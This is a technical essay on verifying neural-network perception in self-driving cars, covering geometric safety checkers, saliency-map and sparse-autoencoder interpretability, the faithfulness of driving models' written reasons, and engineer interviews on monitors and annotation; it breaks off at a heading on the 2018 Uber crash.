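The ten runs without a collision are weak evidence by themselves, since a system that crashed a quarter of the time would still manage ten clean runs about once in eighteen attempts. The case for the checker rests on the geometry. The runs show more about its cost. An obstacle in the next lane was no danger to anybody, yet Perception Simplex stopped for it in nine runs out of ten, because it knows nothing about lanes and has no reaction except a full stop. (A run ended as soon as the car had stopped, so the test didn't show whether it could have moved off again.)

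### Letting the checker and the network talk

Bansal and colleagues' remedy is to let the checker and the planner exchange information. In one direction, if the planner's proposed path fails the check, the checker sends the planner the obstacle's location before taking over. The planner may then propose another path, and the car brakes only if that fails too. The end-to-end learned driver in the main test could not accept such a message. With a different planner in a second simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 runs that had an undetected obstacle in its lane. The car succeeded when the planner began to change lanes before the car was close enough for the checker to brake.

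In the other direction, the checker receives the learned system's estimate of where the lanes are. It still brakes for anything in the car's own lane but only eases off the accelerator for an obstacle in the next lane, which raised the completion rate from 10 to 70 per cent. Safety standards normally forbid a checker to use unverified information from a learned system. Bansal and colleagues argue that it is acceptable if the function supplying the information neither feeds into the function being checked nor depends on it. Lane finding meets this condition when the checker guards against missed obstacles, but a preprocessing step that the obstacle detector relies on does not, because one fault there could both disable the detector and mislead the checker.

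They calculate what happens if lane finding and obstacle detection are both wrong at once. Let *f*₁ be the chance that a lane error makes the car's plan unsafe, *f*₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and *f*₃ the chance that the lane error misleads the checker. The chance of an unsafe plan is then

- *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ without a checker,
- *f*₁ with Perception Simplex,
- *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ with the new design.

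If all three are 0.5, these come to 75, 50 and 62.5 per cent, so the smoother ride comes with some loss of protection. Bansal and colleagues reply that neither design guarantees anything once lane finding fails, and that a car following a misidentified lane is in danger anyway. They are right about the guarantee, but their condition concerns how information flows, and two functions can satisfy it and still fail at the same moment. In their test, a single learned system detected both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar, so low sun or snow on the road might well cause errors in both.

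### Can safety rest on an independent checker?

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has written widely on self-driving car safety, is among those who would give the checker the main responsibility. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016), he and Michael Wagner proposed a design in which the complicated driving functions need only modest assurance, and engineers do their most rigorous work on a simpler monitor that can shut those functions down. Experiments since then support the idea in some important ways. A checker based on geometry has a specification, which a pedestrian detector lacks. It also doesn't change when the manufacturer retrains the network, so its proofs and test hours stay valid. That may be the best argument for the checker, because retraining changes a network's errors unpredictably.

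The usual reply is that the checker has to perceive the world too. Fenn and colleagues raised this for aircraft, and Ferreira and colleagues note that traditional monitors rely on the output of perception without checking it. If engineers give the checker its own network, that network needs a checker as well, but a simple checker can guarantee only simple things. For example, Perception Simplex guarantees that it will detect solid obstacles that are tall enough, provided that the lidar works and the obstacle is standing still or moving away. Bansal and colleagues describe handling road users who cross the car's path as an open problem.

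A child at the kerb shows how much this leaves out. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a child who has been standing still beside the lane steps out 15 metres ahead. Even with only the half-second delay assumed before, the car needs about 21 metres to stop and is still doing about 32 km/h when it reaches the child. At 30 km/h it would have stopped within about 9 metres. But the car would have to slow to 30 before the child steps out, and the only reason to slow down then is that the object on the kerb is a child who might run. The lidar checker would register a litter bin there in the same way. If it slowed the car for every object of that height near the road, the car would drive very slowly along most city streets.

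Some designs make the checker's task easier without adding a neural network to the checker. Aniculaesei and colleagues describe Certified Control, a variant of Simplex by Jackson and others, in which the main controller has to submit evidence with each action it proposes. The monitor checks the evidence and blocks the action if the evidence is insufficient. For a claim that the lane ahead is clear, the evidence could be a selection of lidar points from the road surface. Finding those points may take a complicated program, but engineers can verify the short program that checks whether the points are spread closely enough over the lane. The evidence shows only that the lane is clear now, so it doesn't rule out that a child on the kerb will step into the lane.

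The two sides disagree mainly about how much of the risk a checker covers, and less about what it can do. A checker can catch a detector's failure to report a stopped lorry or a pedestrian already standing in the lane, and these are among the worst failures a learned system can have. The car still relies on the network for anything that depends on recognising people and anticipating what they will do.

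Carmakers have begun to sell cars that combine learned and classical systems. In January 2026 the chip company Nvidia announced that its driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses an end-to-end learned system for most of the driving and runs a separate classical safety system alongside it. The driver must supervise the car and cover whatever both systems miss. To judge how much the classical system adds, an engineer would want to know which obstacles it is certain to detect and at what distance, how often it brakes unnecessarily, and how many objects both systems have missed.

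## Experiments on explaining what a vision network decides

A geometric checker can stop a car in front of a man whom the detector has missed, but engineers can't use it to find out why the detector missed him or whom it will miss next. According to the National Academies report, interpretability would have to become more important in verifying learned components. Interpretability covers any method that helps people understand how a network reaches its outputs. In one of the report's examples, a network meant to distinguish bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence for bears.

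Engineers could use an explanation for four tasks. Someone debugging a detector needs only a plausible hypothesis, because she can test it by changing the data and retraining. Someone choosing what a runtime monitor should watch for needs to learn about weaknesses before they cause harm. An assessor needs evidence that the explanation describes the network and isn't merely plausible. An accident investigator has one recording and wants to know what caused that decision, meaning what would have had to be different for the network to decide otherwise.

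### Heat maps

A heat map colours each pixel of a picture by how much it mattered to one of the network's outputs. The simplest kind uses the gradient. If *S* is the score for "pedestrian" and *x*ᵢ is the brightness of pixel *i*, the map shows ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ, the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets brighter. For a toy network with two pixels and *S* = 2*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂, the map would show 2 and 0.1. For the man at dusk, whose pedestrian score was 0.42, an engineer would hope to learn from the map whether the score came from his legs or from the pavement.

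Gradient maps of real photographs are noisy, so researchers have developed variants. Grad-CAM takes the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer, which highlights a coarse patch of the image. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients as the picture fades in from a blank one, then multiplies each total by the pixel's change in brightness.

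People often judged saliency maps by whether they looked right. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test that doesn't depend on looks. The test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redraws the map at each stage. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains that learning has to change. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same throughout and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines and needs no training.

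With integrated gradients, a bird's outline remained visible after several stages, but the map's split between pixels that raised the score and pixels that lowered it became unrelated to the original almost at once. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to memorise shuffled labels. These networks could only guess on new pictures, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits.

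Such a map could easily mislead an accident investigator. A crisp outline around a pedestrian suggests that the network detected him, but the same outline might appear if the network's weights were random.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the random-weights test depends on the pictures and the task, which complicates the verdict on guided backpropagation. In its experiments, the pictures contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the right object and passed. An engineer should therefore test a method on her own task before trusting it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes how to apply the randomisation tests to detectors. A map that passes may still be wrong, and for real photographs there is no correct map to check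 it against.

Misses cause a more basic problem, since a heat map can only explain an output that the detector produced. If the detector gave the man a candidate box and a score of 0.42, an engineer can trace that score back to pixels. But Zlotnikov and colleagues' tests suggest that detectors often form no usable box for the objects they miss, which leaves no score to trace. Heat maps are therefore more useful for debugging false alarms and doubtful detections than for investigating the misses that worry safety engineers most.

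### Can people find a cue that nobody told them about?

An engineer who already suspects that a network relies on a false cue can look for that cue in a heat map. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined the harder case in which she suspects nothing. They planted false cues in X-rays and dog photographs, such as a striped pattern, a blurred background, or a hospital tag on every hand X-ray from one age group. To test whether a network relied on a cue, they added it to pictures from other classes. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85 per cent of its answers switched to the cue's class, and as sound if fewer than 10 per cent did for every cue.

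When the tag was in the image, heat maps highlighted it for both faulty and sound networks. Adebayo and colleagues scored each map by its similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag. Two unrelated natural photographs score less than 0.005 on this measure. For dog breeds, plain gradient maps scored 0.71 on faulty networks and 0.76 on sound ones. An engineer could not have told from a highlighted tag which network depended on it. Blurred backgrounds were hard to detect even for someone who knew to look for them.

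The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible false cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
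|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The explanations lowered the unwarned participants' rating of faulty networks from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a carmaker whose reviewers gave that rating might well release the model. Participants who saw influential training pictures rated sound and faulty networks the same. Only participants who had both a warning and scores for named concepts rejected the faulty network.

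TCAV measures how strongly a network's score for a class depends on a concept chosen by the user. An engineer could use it to test whether the "pedestrian" score depends on the stripes of a crossing. It is useful for debugging and for showing an assessor that the team has checked a list of known false cues, but it can't reveal cues that aren't on the list.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown false cues. It proposes a score for comparing explanation methods of every type. A good score would show that an explanation contains information about the false cue, but a team would still have to check that its engineers notice it.

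People also struggle to judge from an explanation whether a single answer is right. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, recruited 950 people online for 19 small studies. In one, participants saw a photograph of a bird and a Grad-CAM map for the network's answer, but not the name of the species. They accepted 72 per cent of the correct answers and 67 per cent of the wrong ones. In another, participants saw maps for four possible answers and had to pick the correct one. They succeeded 71 per cent of the time when the network was right but 26 per cent when it was wrong, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

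Most participants knew little about machine learning, and an engineer who looks at pedestrian detections every day would probably do better. Still, a carmaker shouldn't expect a remote operator to catch the network's errors from heat maps, and a convincing map is poor evidence for an assessor. Kim and colleagues also found that automatic measures of whether a map covers the right object were almost unrelated to people's confidence in the network's answer.

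### Looking for features inside the network

A heat map shows where the network found something but not what it found. Girshick and colleagues found single units that responded mostly to people or text, but most units respond to several unrelated things. A network can also store more features than it has units by spreading each feature over many of them. Researchers try to separate these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second, much smaller network trained on the first one's internal values.

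Suppose that one layer describes a scene with a list of 256 numbers, *x*. The autoencoder learns a table *D*, whose columns each represent a possible feature, and for every scene a list *z* of how strongly each feature is present. Training minimises the reconstruction error

‖*x* − *Dz*‖²

while allowing only a few entries of *z*, say 64, to differ from zero. The hope is that a description made of few parts will have parts that people can recognise. To name a feature, engineers look at the scenes in which its entry in *z* is highest.

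*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) applied this to GTRS and iPad, two end-to-end driving models that score many candidate paths and choose the best. The preferred autoencoder for GTRS reproduced 99.5 per cent of the variation in the layer's values. It had several features for a car ahead, which differed in how sensitive they were to the car's distance, type and colour. It also had a feature for yellow road markings at left turns.

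A feature that is active when the car brakes didn't necessarily cause the braking. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), which concerns language models, stresses that a causal claim requires changing the feature and measuring what happens. It also cites cases in which such changes pushed a model in the opposite direction to the intended one. Motzkus and Bernhard did make this kind of test. They set one feature *i* to its average value and recorded the change in each of the model's scores *f*:

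effect of feature *i* = average of |*f*(*z*) − *f*(*z* with *zᵢ* set to its average)|.

The car-ahead features affected every score, including the one for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to the training data, in which a car close ahead often indicates a junction. An engineer can act on such a finding before an accident by collecting scenes with a red light and no car ahead and checking whether the model still stops. If it doesn't, she has found a fault to repair and a condition for a monitor to detect.

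Three features in the driving model seemed harmful because one lowered several scores and the other two were closely correlated with it. Setting all three to zero raised the overall driving score on a standard benchmark from 0.50 to 0.59. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 0.92 to 0.97, and the score for staying on the drivable area rose from 0.75 to 0.88, but the score for progress along the route fell from 0.64 to 0.54.

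So the features do cause decisions, but Motzkus and Bernhard don't assign a meaning to these three. The car became more cautious, which by itself would improve most safety scores, and nobody can say whether the change repaired a specific fault. Engineers could work out the effects of changing ε in the classical pipeline in advance, but for a change like this one they have to run the benchmark. They would also have to treat the altered model as a new version and count its new errors.

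In one of the simplest tests, Motzkus and Bernhard removed the rear camera's picture from iPad, and none of the features changed. An assessor could use this result directly, because a safety argument that relied on this camera to detect a vehicle approaching from behind would have been wrong, even though the camera was working and connected to the network.

A catalogue of features is less dependable as general evidence about a model. Motzkus and Bernhard say that naming every feature is generally not feasible. Heat maps for single features can mislead, and work on the vision model DINO suggests that some highlight everything except the object the feature responds to. The catalogue also depends on the autoencoder's design. The researchers tried versions with 64 to 1,024 features, and inserting one type into the driving model cut its score from 0.52 to 0.15. After the carmaker retrains the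 driving model, engineers have to fit a new autoencoder and name its features again.

The method would be most useful for accident investigation if engineers had catalogued and tested the features beforehand. An investigator could then check whether a "person at the kerb" feature was active just before the crash. If it was, the fault probably lies in how the model used that information. If it wasn't, the model may have failed to detect the person, or may have represented the person through features that nobody has named.

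### Networks designed to be readable

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use models that are interpretable to begin with. An explanation that always agreed with the network would have to be as complicated as the network, so any simpler one must be wrong somewhere. She also rejected the common belief that an interpretable model must be less accurate.

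Rudin helped develop ProtoPNet, which applies this idea to pictures. During training it selects prototypes, small patches of training pictures that are typical of a class. It then compares a new picture with every prototype and adds up the weighted similarities. For the man at dusk, the explanation might be that one part of the picture resembles the trouser legs in a certain training photograph. Concept-based models instead estimate properties that people have chosen, such as "upright" or "has two legs", and then work out the class from those estimates.

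An assessor can check the final sum in such a model, but a neural network still computes the similarities and the concepts. Kim and colleagues asked people to rate how similar the matched patches were. For ProtoTree, a related model that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, the correlation between people's ratings and the model's was only 0.06. They also cite research showing that the concepts a model learns can fail to match the real-world concepts they are named after. For example, the number labelled "has two legs" might partly reflect the pavement under the legs.

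These explanations didn't reliably reveal errors either. Participants accepted 54 per cent of ProtoPNet's wrong answers. Even when the model was right, participants asked to pick the correct answer out of four succeeded only 55 per cent of the time with ProtoPNet and 34 per cent with ProtoTree. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* hid the models' similarity values and asked for finely graded ratings, which people give inconsistently. The objection is reasonable, and a specialist with the full explanation might do better. But the full explanation is hard to take in, since ProtoPNet lists ten prototypes for each answer and ProtoTree has 511 decision points.

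How much accuracy these designs lose depends on the model and the task. According to Kim and colleagues, developers of these designs usually report accuracy competitive with an ordinary network, although some explanations do reduce it. Sorting photographs of birds is much easier than finding partly hidden pedestrians, so the bird results don't show how much accuracy a car's perception system would lose.

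Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate an unexplained model would have to be before they preferred it. The average answer was 6.2 per cent for identifying birds and 10.9 per cent for self-driving cars, so people valued explanations more when the risk was greater. Giving up that much accuracy in a pedestrian detector could mean missing roughly a hundred more people in every thousand, a large loss to accept for explanations that did so little to help the same participants recognise errors.

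Smaller design choices can make a network easier to interpret with fewer drawbacks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a transformer that lets engineers see what each patch of a picture contributed. Its heat maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised its weights, so the maps depend on what the network learned. GTRS scores collisions, traffic lights and lane keeping separately, whereas iPad concentrates on an overall score. With separate scores, an engineer debugging a bad path or an investigator after a crash can check which score was wrong.

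Motzkus and Bernhard recommend having the network score violations directly. The current traffic-light score is highest when there is no traffic light, so a heat map for a high score has nothing to highlight. A score for running a red light would have to depend on the light.

### Driving models that write out their reasons

Some recent driving models, called vision-language-action models, produce a sentence such as "slow down to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" along with the path. The sentence appeals to investigators and assessors because it is easy to read and takes little storage. Its value to them depends on whether the stated reason determined the path.

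*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how Nvidia trained one of these models. The developers started with a pretrained model that handles images and text, and added a part that predicts paths. People and software labelled recorded drives with short explanations linking each driving decision to its causes, and the model trained on these examples. A final stage of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for the quality of its reasoning, the consistency between its reasoning and its actions, and the quality of its path.

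This process doesn't guarantee that the sentence reports the model's own decision. As *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains, Alpamayo learns to write by reproducing the labelled explanation and learns to drive by reproducing the recorded path. A model could do well at both without connecting them. The part that produces the path has access to the model's processed camera images and the car's recent motion as well as the sentence, so it can produce a path without using the sentence.

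In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), Song and colleagues trained driving models with and without various kinds of information. Leaving out the written reasoning barely changed the quality of the planned paths, while leaving out the car's own motion and the navigation instructions changed it a lot. They suggested that the reasoning is a by-product of training and doesn't drive the plan. They compared models trained in different ways, so the experiment didn't show what happens inside one model when its stated reason changes.

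Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether the reasons a driving model states affect the path it plans. They edited the reasons of four trained models, for example changing "nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" to call for a nudge to the right. They measured how far the path moved and subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase that kept the original meaning. For scale, they compared the result with how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. The percentages below come from their measurements.

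| Model | Path change when the text was removed | Path change when the decision was rewritten | Unedited paths that went to the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.2% | 19% | 71 of 155 |
| ORION (different test scenes) | 7% | −1% | too few cases |

Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to the meaning of its text, but rewriting the decision in that text still moved its path only about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did. AutoVLA reacted more to the removal of its text than to a change in the text's meaning, yet its paths nearly always went to the side the text had stated. The model also receives driving instructions as input, so one likely explanation is that the text and the path both follow the instruction, in which case the text would describe the manoeuvre correctly without having caused it.

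The Alpamayo models went to the stated side about half the time, as expected by chance. That probably overstates the problem, because Manalu and colleagues judged the side by where the path ended. A car that nudges left within its lane on a road that bends right will end up on the right. An alarm for disagreement between the sentence and the path would need a better measure, because this one would set it off in about half of these cases.

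Manalu and colleagues also used image-editing software to remove the object that a model had named as its reason, such as a stopped lorry, and ran the model again. They tested three of the models this way, on more than 400 objects in total. The new sentences consistently stopped mentioning the missing object, which shows that the text depends on the picture, but the new path didn't always match the new sentence. After a crash, "slow down for the pedestrian" in the log would therefore be reasonable evidence that the model had detected a pedestrian, but weak evidence that the pedestrian had affected its choice of path. To establish the cause, an investigator would have to replay the recording with the pedestrian removed and see whether the path changed, which requires access to the model as well as the log.

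Developers can train a model so that its stated reasons agree more closely with its driving decisions. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) has the model fill in fixed fields instead of writing freely, so that a program can check the reasons against the chosen manoeuvre and reward consistency. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model decides. They compared Alpamayo models on 200 scenes, before and after reinforcement learning, and found that paths often improved even when the written reasons stayed the same or got worse.

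Foutter and colleagues then trained another network to check five links, including whether the description fits the scene, whether the justification follows from the description, and whether the path carries out the stated manoeuvre. Using this network's outputs as a reward improved their measure of faithfulness by 4 per cent over training for agreement between reason and action, and by 18 per cent over training for accurate paths alone. The model also responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading model to artificially created rare situations. They acknowledge that a model can pass all five checks and still choose its path by a process other than the one it describes. An assessor therefore learns more from a failed check than from a passed one.

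In the strictest form of faithfulness that Foutter and colleagues define, the car's path depends on the scene only through the written reasoning. Such a model would help an investigator because its log would contain the reason the car acted on. But if the reasoning left out a man in a dark coat, nothing else in the model could make the car brake for him. Alpamayo has direct access to the camera images, which makes its written reasoning less trustworthy as an explanation but may let the car slow down for someone the reasoning omits.

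## What engineers say in interviews

Explaining a network's decisions takes time, and some teams put it off. An engineer on Precog, a Swedish research project on perception for automated driving, said the team was trying to get the whole system working first and would study why it worked later. Another participant expected to look inside a network once its limitations showed. The delay is understandable, since explanations such as heat maps are of little use until the car can drive reliably in its lane. But some choices that make a network easier to interpret, such as scoring collisions and traffic lights separately, have to come before training.

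*Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) reports on interviews with 19 people from three carmakers, a supplier and a data-labelling company. The researchers held seven sessions between December 2021 and April 2022, most with several people at once, and then discussed the findings at a workshop with 25 participants, five of whom they had already interviewed. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people one at a time. Eight worked at companies in fields such as cars, industrial cameras and telecommunications, and two were academics who had previously worked in industry.

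The samples are small and drawn largely from Swedish researchers' contacts. The studies share authors, so they are not fully independent. The interviewees described what they found difficult, but nobody counted how often those difficulties led to a failure on the road. The Precog interviews also predate driving models such as Alpamayo.

### Monitors in practice

In the ten individual interviews, engineers described 17 challenges that fall into six groups: unexplained decisions, missing conditions for runtime checks, missing guidelines for choosing data, the computing power that monitors need, unclear operating conditions, and unsuitable safety standards.

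A monitor is easiest to design when engineers have a failure model, an account of how a fault in one part spreads until the system fails, because they can then put a check along that path. Four of the ten interviewees said they could see only the network's inputs and outputs. One of them, a developer and test engineer for automated driving, said that when the car behaved wrongly, the team couldn't tell whether the classification, the planning or the execution was at fault. In a modular system, a log of the detected objects would help to answer that. But the team's supplier did not want to share the details, so some of the opacity came from the business arrangement rather than the network.

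Even with full access, engineers have to decide when the monitor should raise an alarm, and five interviewees had trouble defining suitable measures. A functional safety manager said, "We say confidence, that's really important. But what can actually go wrong here?" A team can't tell how useful an alarm for low confidence scores is until it has measured the alarm's diagnostic coverage. Heyn and colleagues recommend relating confidence to measured performance before using it in a monitor.

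The computers in cars also limit what a monitor can do. Suppose a camera takes ten pictures a second and the network needs 60 of the 100 milliseconds available for each. A monitor that reruns the network five times to see how much its answers vary would need another 300 milliseconds. A check for a blurred picture would fit easily but detects far fewer problems. The test engineer suggested that the monitor might run on a separate device. That would also help prevent software without a safety rating from corrupting the memory or communications of safety-rated software on the same computer, a problem the safety manager raised. But a Precog participant warned that adding many redundant sensors and computers would cost the customer money and drain the car's battery.

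The test engineer also said that a monitor that checks the detector's output reduces the number of correct detections. If a detector finds 950 of 1,000 pedestrians and the monitor wrongly rejects 2 per cent of those detections, 931 remain. The engineer still thought the monitor was good for safety, but that depends on what the car does with a rejected detection. If the car ignores the 19 rejected pedestrians, the monitor has added 19 misses, but if it slows down for them, the main effect is a longer journey.

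Because the standards fit learned components poorly, teams often place the safety requirements on a conventional monitor and none on the network. A developer of perception functions objected, "It should be the combination of the two that makes up safety." Suppose the network misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and the monitor catches 90 per cent of those misses, so together they miss 1 in 10,000. If an update raises the network's miss rate to 1 in 100, the combined rate rises to 1 in 1,000, although the monitor works as before. A team that has set no safety requirement for the network may not notice the increase.

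Engineers had been more hopeful about monitors a few years earlier. In six workshops, Borg and colleagues discussed a "safety cage" with Swedish automotive experts. The cage would check for unfamiliar inputs and hand over to a conventional "safe track" without machine learning. The experts strongly encouraged the researchers to develop the idea, but the project had not yet built it, and a check for unfamiliar inputs can't catch the errors a network makes on familiar ones. The later complaints about monitors also call for some caution, because five of the eight quotations about them come from the same test engineer.

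### Where requirements stop dividing

Engineers normally divide a requirement until each part is small enough to build and test. For example, they can use "the car must stop for pedestrians" to work out how hard the brakes must work and how far ahead the perception system must detect a pedestrian. In the Precog interviews, 17 of the 19 participants discussed this process, and several said that it fails when it reaches the neural network.

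An engineer can estimate from the car's function how accurate perception has to be. The next step would be to work out how precise the labels must be, or how many pictures taken at dusk the team needs. One participant explained that this depends on how the software works, so the system engineer has to pass the question to the developers, and information can get lost on the way. Another could specify camera image sharpness exactly but said that its effect on a learning algorithm's performance was not at all linear. Six of the ten individual interviewees said that requirements for data variety or criteria for when a dataset is complete were missing. One had received a requirement to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked what that meant.

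Customers' requirements can be equally hard to use. According to Heyn and colleagues, an interviewee who worked on vision systems received requests such as "I should never miss a single pedestrian, ever", and broke them down until each component had a feasible target. The Precog interviews also describe how redundancy helps meet such requirements. Several algorithms and sensors look for the same pedestrian, and the engineers assume that they are very unlikely to all miss at once. That assumption is safe only if the channels fail independently, and experiments with similar networks give good reason to doubt that they do. Some participants wanted the channels to use different methods and preferably different datasets, which should help, but somebody would still have to measure how often the channels miss together.

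The participants disagreed about how much of the traditional process still applies. One thought that breaking down requirements could not capture an autonomous vehicle's behaviour, and preferred to start with rough requirements and learn from tests. Another described a conventional hierarchy in which engineers start with a safety goal, look for what could violate it in each function, and add protection there. The two may have had different parts of the car in mind, since a third said that classical methods were hard to follow for the learned part but still worked for the rest.

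One participant warned that a slight error in a learned component can degrade the entire system completely. Thresholds are one possible cause, since a very small drop in a pedestrian's score can stop the planner from receiving that pedestrian at all. Graceful degradation depends on the car having some warning before it loses an ability, and here it would have none. A single remark can't show how common such failures are. Other participants said the cause can be hard to find afterwards, because each module may work as intended while the combination behaves strangely.

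### What carmakers can ask of a supplier

Carmakers have traditionally written a specification, sent it to several suppliers and chosen the cheapest offer. A Precog interviewee said this was already hard with classical software and is close to impossible with learned software, because the customer discovers what data the system needs during development. The interviewee's company had passed over the cheapest supplier, and possibly the most accurate one, for people it could work with who would adapt without reopening the contract.

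Closer cooperation could give carmakers the training records that an ordinary supplier keeps confidential. One interviewee said a carmaker must show it has done its own checks and can't just take a supplier's word that the system will work. It needs to know what data the supplier used, especially if a case goes to court. Another said engineers could see such material from a normal supplier only at on-site reviews. At the workshop, transparency received about nine of the 46 votes on business topics, second to shared tools.

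Even with access, engineers still need a way to judge what is good enough. Carmakers were pressing for better-defined quality measures, and an interviewee who faced this pressure said that suppliers also found them very hard to devise. A similar problem arises with components that involve no camera network. One participant had never seen a satellite positioning supplier produce a study showing that its data met a particular safety integrity level, and described choosing a supplier as a leap of faith.

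### Consistent labels or precise boxes?

Annotation contracts often focus on how closely a box fits an object. A Precog interviewee saw a bigger problem in hundreds of annotators interpreting the instructions differently, so that the same type of object is labelled as one class in one image and another in the next. Heyn and colleagues therefore recommend focusing on consistency. Nobody at their workshop voted for pixel precision. Consistency received the most votes of the annotation topics, but only about five of 31, one more than each of three other topics.

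The arithmetic of training supports the recommendation. Suppose half the annotators label riders of electric scooters "pedestrian" and the other half label them "cyclist", although the pictures look alike. If *q* is the share labelled "pedestrian" and *p* is the network's score for that class, the average loss is

−*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. Training therefore pushes the score towards 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, a tiny change in the picture can make the detection appear or disappear. By comparison, a box that is two pixels too tall makes a pedestrian 40 metres away seem about 2 metres nearer. Precision matters more at a distance, because at 100 metres the same error comes to about 10 metres.

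Some inconsistency in annotations comes from gaps in the instructions. One participant asked which lane a car is in while it changes lanes, and how annotators should then place the vehicles around it. Another wondered whether an unsure annotator should guess or mark the object as unclear. Time limits make the inconsistency worse, since a person with 20 seconds per image can't study every detail. The interviewees agreed that costs rise in proportion to the number of annotated images but exponentially with annotation quality, so a team with a fixed budget has to choose between more labels and better ones.

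Later studies have examined labelling as a source of faults. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) covers six companies and four research institutes in Europe and the UK, and classifies annotation errors by type, cause and effect. Practitioners called the result a "failure-mode catalogue" and compared it to failure mode and effects analysis, a classical method in which engineers list how each part can fail and the consequences. They thought it would help them trace errors to their causes and review suppliers. Engineers can therefore build a failure model for the labelling process, even though they have none for the network. Saeeda (2025), in *RE for AI in Practice*, similarly describes how flaws in annotation requirements spread through development. These are practitioners' accounts, and measuring the errors requires inspecting the datasets.

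Researchers continue to study these problems from the industry's side. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026) covers requirements, and *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) collects practitioners' views on information from the test set getting into training. This can easily happen with video. If a team randomly splits the frames of one drive between the training and test sets, almost every test frame has a near-copy in the training set, and the test result will look better than it should.

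### Classical methods that still work

For *Automotive safety and machine learning*, Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018) asked two functional safety experts about seven techniques in ISO 26262 that Salay and colleagues thought needed adapting. The experts answered in writing and then in separate interviews of 48 and 30 minutes. They thought existing tools already covered three of the techniques: automatic code analysis and two measures of how thoroughly tests exercise the code's branches.

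Engineers learn little about a network from passing a code coverage test, because the program performs much the same multiplications and additions for every picture, so a few test images can exercise nearly all of its code. The experts were more interested in whether a slight change to the input causes a large change in the output. They also wanted to place requirements on the network's training and design rather than try to understand its individual connections. This is the most direct support in the interviews for reviewing the training process, but it comes from only two people.

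Engineers also disagree about whether they can borrow the methods used for hardware. A principal engineer in the individual interviews noted that ISO 26262 gives guidance on acceptable fault rates for hardware but not for software. The workshops held by Borg and colleagues had left open whether a misclassification could count as a hardware failure, with the same numerical targets. One important weakness of the comparison is that a worn-out chip affects only one car, whereas every car with the same network will make the same mistake on the same picture.

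Borg and colleagues also surveyed 49 practitioners in July and August 2017. Twenty worked mainly on cars and 14 in aerospace. Only ten thought their organisation was well prepared to verify safety-critical machine learning. Nobody claimed to be an expert in machine learning, but respondents who knew more about it tended to rate the black-box problem as more important (the correlation was 0.61). The worry therefore doesn't seem to come from unfamiliarity with the technology.

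The respondents considered simulated tests the most promising remedy, while the research literature had concentrated on mathematical proof, control theory and probability. Precog participants were divided about simulation. One pointed out that some traffic situations are too dangerous to stage with a driver in the car. Another thought simulated camera and lidar data were not yet realistic enough for validation, and that proving them useful would probably take more real data than a team would need without them. Even with unrealistic images, a simulation can reveal that the planner brakes too late when a child steps off the kerb, but it can't show how often a real camera would miss the child.

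## Crashes, recalls and repairs on public roads

Crash investigators, like some of the interviewed engineers, struggle to tell which part of a driving system failed unless the developer shares its logs. Uber shared its logs after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, so the official report describes the system's decisions almost to the moment of impact.

### The Uber crash

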